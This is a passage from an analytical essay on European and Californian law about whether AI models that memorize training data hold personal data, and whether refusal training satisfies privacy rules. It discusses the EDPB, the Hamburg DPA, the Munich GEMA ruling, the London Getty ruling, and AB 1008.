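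This legal standard is looser than Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. A model could fail their test and still count as legally anonymous if recovering the secret would take extreme effort. If a phone number were as hard to extract from a model as the least probable book passages Cooper and colleagues found in Llama, the risk would surely be insignificant.

Refusal training is one of what the EDPB calls measures regarding a model's outputs. The EDPB says these measures may make it harder to get personal data through queries without stopping someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. It also says that any assessment of anonymity should consider direct access. Refusal training alone therefore can't make a model anonymous if anyone can download its weights and people can in practice recover personal data it has memorized.

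A model available only as a service is harder to assess. The EDPB accepts that a regulator could reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. Most commercial chatbots lie between the two, because millions of people can query them but very few can access the weights. The relevant risk is still what a determined person could achieve, rather than the chance that one question will succeed. If someone is reasonably likely to send 10,000 requests, the refusing model in the first section's invented example is not anonymous.

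The EDPB advises that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The experimental evidence fits this advice well. In CanaryBench, for instance, an automated search failed to extract some planted codes that leaked in response to other prompts. The EDPB also asks regulators to examine what the developer did before and during training, including filtering the data and, "crucially", using techniques such as differential privacy.

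If the regulator can't confirm that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that says its model stores no personal data therefore bears the burden of proof and needs documents and test results to support the claim.

### A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful

Most developers don't need their models to be anonymous, because they can rely on a legitimate interest under the GDPR. To do so, they must show that their purpose is lawful, that they need the personal data to achieve it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. In the last step, known as the balancing test, protections that reduce the harm to people count in the developer's favor.

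Refusals can help here. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that may reduce the risk, along with training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". It also suggests letting people report when a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer can try to make the model unlearn the data. But these measures are in addition to the developer's other duties, so a developer whose model refused every request for personal data would still have to justify collecting the data and respect people's right to object.

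If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The regulator may also consider what the developer could do to fix the problem, such as retraining. A company that took over someone else's model has to check how it was made, in as much detail as the risks require.

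### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, one of Germany's regional regulators reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. On this view, a company does not process personal data by keeping a model on its server, even if someone else trained the model unlawfully, and people's right to have their data erased doesn't extend to the model.

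The authority's argument starts with how a model splits text into tokens. The name Mia Müller might become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which the authority regards as a fact about the German language, not about a person. It contrasts these tokens with identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, whose purpose is to point to a particular person or their property.

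This describes common names well but memorized strings poorly. A model that gives the right phone number after a person's name has learned more than how digits usually follow one another. The individual tokens are meaningless, but so are the individual letters of a name on paper. The authority also points out, correctly, that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all its training data, but this doesn't help a person whose number leaks.

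Second, the Hamburg DPA doubts that anyone is reasonably likely to use extraction attacks, because they take expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results. Deliberately overcoming a model's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. The authority knew that extracting data from ChatGPT had cost about $200, but objected that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' pay or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

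Those are fair objections to treating $200 as the full price. But the researchers needed the nine terabytes to prove that the output came from training data, while an attacker who wants a working phone number can check it by calling. Some leaks don't even require an attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave Zhang and Mireshghallah some Enron employees' email addresses when they simply asked, though a few may have been guesses.

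The authority has better support for its warning that a model can produce real details by coincidence. Luo and colleagues found this with email addresses.

Under the Hamburg view, refusals could satisfy much of what the law requires of a finished model, because the legal duties apply to the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority recommends filters to prevent extraction. Developers would still need a legal basis for using personal data in training.

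German regulators did not all agree. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that in October 2024 the Baden-Württemberg authority thought a person could be identifiable even when data take the form of coded numbers. The authority told providers to assess whether outsiders could get personal data out of their systems. Hamburg's regulator called its own paper a contribution to the debate. In December 2024, the EDPB's opinion sided with the case-by-case approach.

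### Rules about what goes into training

European regulators have since paid more attention to the data that developers collect. The EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* on July 7, 2026, and took public comments until October 30. The draft advises developers to define precisely what they want to collect, skip websites that typically hold certain kinds of personal data, and filter the results by format, which can catch phone numbers and email addresses. It also recommends deleting or anonymizing personal data as soon as possible.

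The balancing test in this draft also counts measures against memorization, attacks and the repetition of training data. A developer could therefore cite refusal training, but only as one item among many, and it couldn't make up for collecting data the developer didn't need. *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary from Privacy World, reports that the EDPB concedes in the draft that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned, and criticizes the requirements for not always taking this into account. For secrets, though, the concession is a good reason to put the strictest requirements before training, when deletion still works.

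At the same meeting, the board adopted guidelines on anonymization. According to the IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), they take into account *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice. The court held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal for an organization that can reverse the replacement but not for one that can't. One could infer that a company that only uses a chatbot might be able to treat the underlying model as anonymous even when the developer could not, but this would be hard to defend for a company that held the weights and could extract the data itself.

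Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more than most regulators because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. In much of that work, companies voluntarily show the commission their plans before a launch so that it can ask for changes. The commission reports a large rise in such contacts about AI. It groups its observations on AI under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions, with no separate heading for memorization. These headings mostly cover questions a company has to answer before or during training.

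The Data Protection Commission followed this on December 4 with its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read in users' email and messaging accounts. These would have included messages from people who had never used the agents and did not know about them. The commission told the companies that such training violates the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. It also told them not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, without fully complying with the law.

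Refusal could not satisfy this rule, because training on private communications is itself the violation. The rule also protects secrets better than anything a developer could do afterward, since a model can't memorize a password from an email it never trained on. However, the commitments cover future training on private communications, and the statement doesn't deal with what existing models have memorized from the web.

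### Personal data in the Digital Omnibus

The European test depends on what counts as personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing that definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law on data and technology. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the proposal, information would not necessarily have been personal data just because somebody could use it to identify a person. A company might then have argued that a model's weights were not personal data in its hands because it had no means of extracting anyone's details, even if others did.

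In February 2026, the two main European privacy bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS (which supervises the EU's own institutions), urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, which they said would considerably weaken the protection of individuals (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). On October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had decided to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament still has to agree on its own position before negotiations can start. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it expects to do so in February. So the definition has not changed, and the test in the EDPB's opinion still applies.

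The member states agreed to make training easier. According to Rudl, companies with a legitimate interest could train on personal data without replacing the names, and people would keep their right to object. The privacy group noyb is much more critical. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would presume such an interest for almost any use of personal data connected with AI, and that the safeguards in the text already apply. For sensitive data, an earlier paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested an exception limited to data that a developer picks up incidentally and did not set out to use.

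If these changes became law, developers would have a stronger legal basis for training on personal data, but their models would memorize just as much of it. Training a model to refuse requests for a person's data would not satisfy that person's objection to its use in training. If the objection arrived after training, the developer would still have the technical problem of removing the data from the model.

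### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Courts have considered mainly in copyright cases whether a model contains its training data. Two rulings in November 2025, a week apart, seem to contradict each other.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training data and that users are responsible for what they ask the chatbot to write. The regional court rejected both arguments on November 11. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights in a reproducible form, and that this counted as a copy under copyright law even though the weights express the text only as probabilities. It also found that the chatbot's replies infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed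 to Munich's higher regional court.

The court concluded that the model must have memorized the lyrics because they were too long and too distinctive for it to have produced them by chance. The extraction studies use similar reasoning.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On November 4 the High Court rejected this argument. It found that training had exposed the model to Getty's pictures and changed its weights, but that the weights did not store the pictures, and it held that something that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this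 point.

The two courts answered different questions. GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty's argument did not depend on showing that Stable Diffusion had memorized particular photographs, because Getty claimed that copying during training was enough to make the model an infringing copy. The rulings are therefore compatible as statements of fact, since a model can memorize some works and not others, as Cooper and colleagues found with books.

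Refusals would have prevented the infringement that the Munich court found in ChatGPT's replies, but not the one it found in the weights. In practice, they might still have protected OpenAI, because GEMA used the replies to prove what the weights contained. If ChatGPT had reliably refused to give the lyrics, GEMA would have needed other evidence, such as access to the weights. Refusals made no difference in the London case because the court did not think the model held any copies.

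Neither ruling settles how privacy law treats a memorized secret. Copyright protects original expression, so it covers a song but not a fact such as a phone number. The GDPR covers the phone number, whether or not anyone has copied it word for word, and also covers false statements about a person. A copyright court asks whether the weights hold a copy of a protected work, while a data protection regulator asks how likely it is that someone could obtain information about a person. Each law also has its own exceptions, so finding that a model holds data does not decide the case under either law.

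The Munich judgment does matter to privacy law on one point. The court did not accept that text stops being stored when a model turns it into probabilities, an idea on which the Hamburg authority's case depends heavily. A privacy court would not have to follow the judgment, but it would probably hear the same technical evidence.

### California's AB 1008

California's legislature addressed the question in 2024 by passing AB 1008, which took effect on January 1, 2025. The law amends the California Consumer Privacy Act to make clear that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output personal information.

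The statute's wording makes it hard to argue that a model can't contain personal information because its weights are only numbers. It also covers what a system is capable of outputting, not just what it usually outputs. A model that refuses a thousand requests for personal information and answers the next one is capable of outputting it, so refusal alone would probably not take a system outside the law. The statute doesn't specify whether a system is "capable" of an output that appears only after someone has fine-tuned the model or bypassed its safeguards.

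AB 1008 establishes that a model can contain personal information, but it doesn't give everyone whose information is in a model the right to have it removed. Under the California act, people can ask a business to delete the personal information that it collected from them. This covers conversations that a chatbot company collected from its own users and trained on, but not a stranger's phone number that it scraped from a web page. The act also excludes much publicly available information.

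### The developers' best case

The best argument for relying on refusals is that nearly everyone who uses a chatbot can only send it messages, and the company can limit, monitor and filter those exchanges. If such a person is extremely unlikely to obtain somebody's secret, it arguably matters little what the weights contain.

The lawsuit between news publishers and OpenAI has produced unusually good data on how often ChatGPT reproduces articles in ordinary use. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text copied from the publishers' articles and found 24 cases, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. When they deliberately tried to extract text, they recovered more, but still only parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and other works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each. These attempts used more than 250 million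 prompts, some of them to models that the public can't use.

These figures support the claim that ChatGPT rarely recites news articles to ordinary users. They are weaker evidence about secrets, because the experts were looking for passages of published text and would not have counted a leaked phone number. A very low rate can also produce many cases, since 0.00012% of a billion conversations is 1,200.

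An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose a chatbot gave out one woman's home address every time someone asked for it, and ten people asked in 20 million conversations. The overall rate would be lower than the one OpenAI's expert found, yet all ten people would get her address. It therefore matters that the EDPB wants the likelihood to be insignificant for any person whose data the developer used, not just on average.

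The argument that the public can't practically extract most memorized secrets may well be right for a closed chatbot with strict limits on requests, though the company's staff or anyone who steals the weights could still extract them. It is weaker for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, so OpenAI's decision to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform strengthens its case. The argument doesn't apply to downloadable models at all.

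A developer could make this argument openly by stating who can access the model, which attacks the developer tried, how many requests each attack used, and how often the attacks succeeded on text the model was known to have memorized. A regulator could check that statement. The developer would also be claiming much less than OpenAI did in its assurance to the Copyright Office, because the statement would cover what users can extract from the model but not what the model stores.
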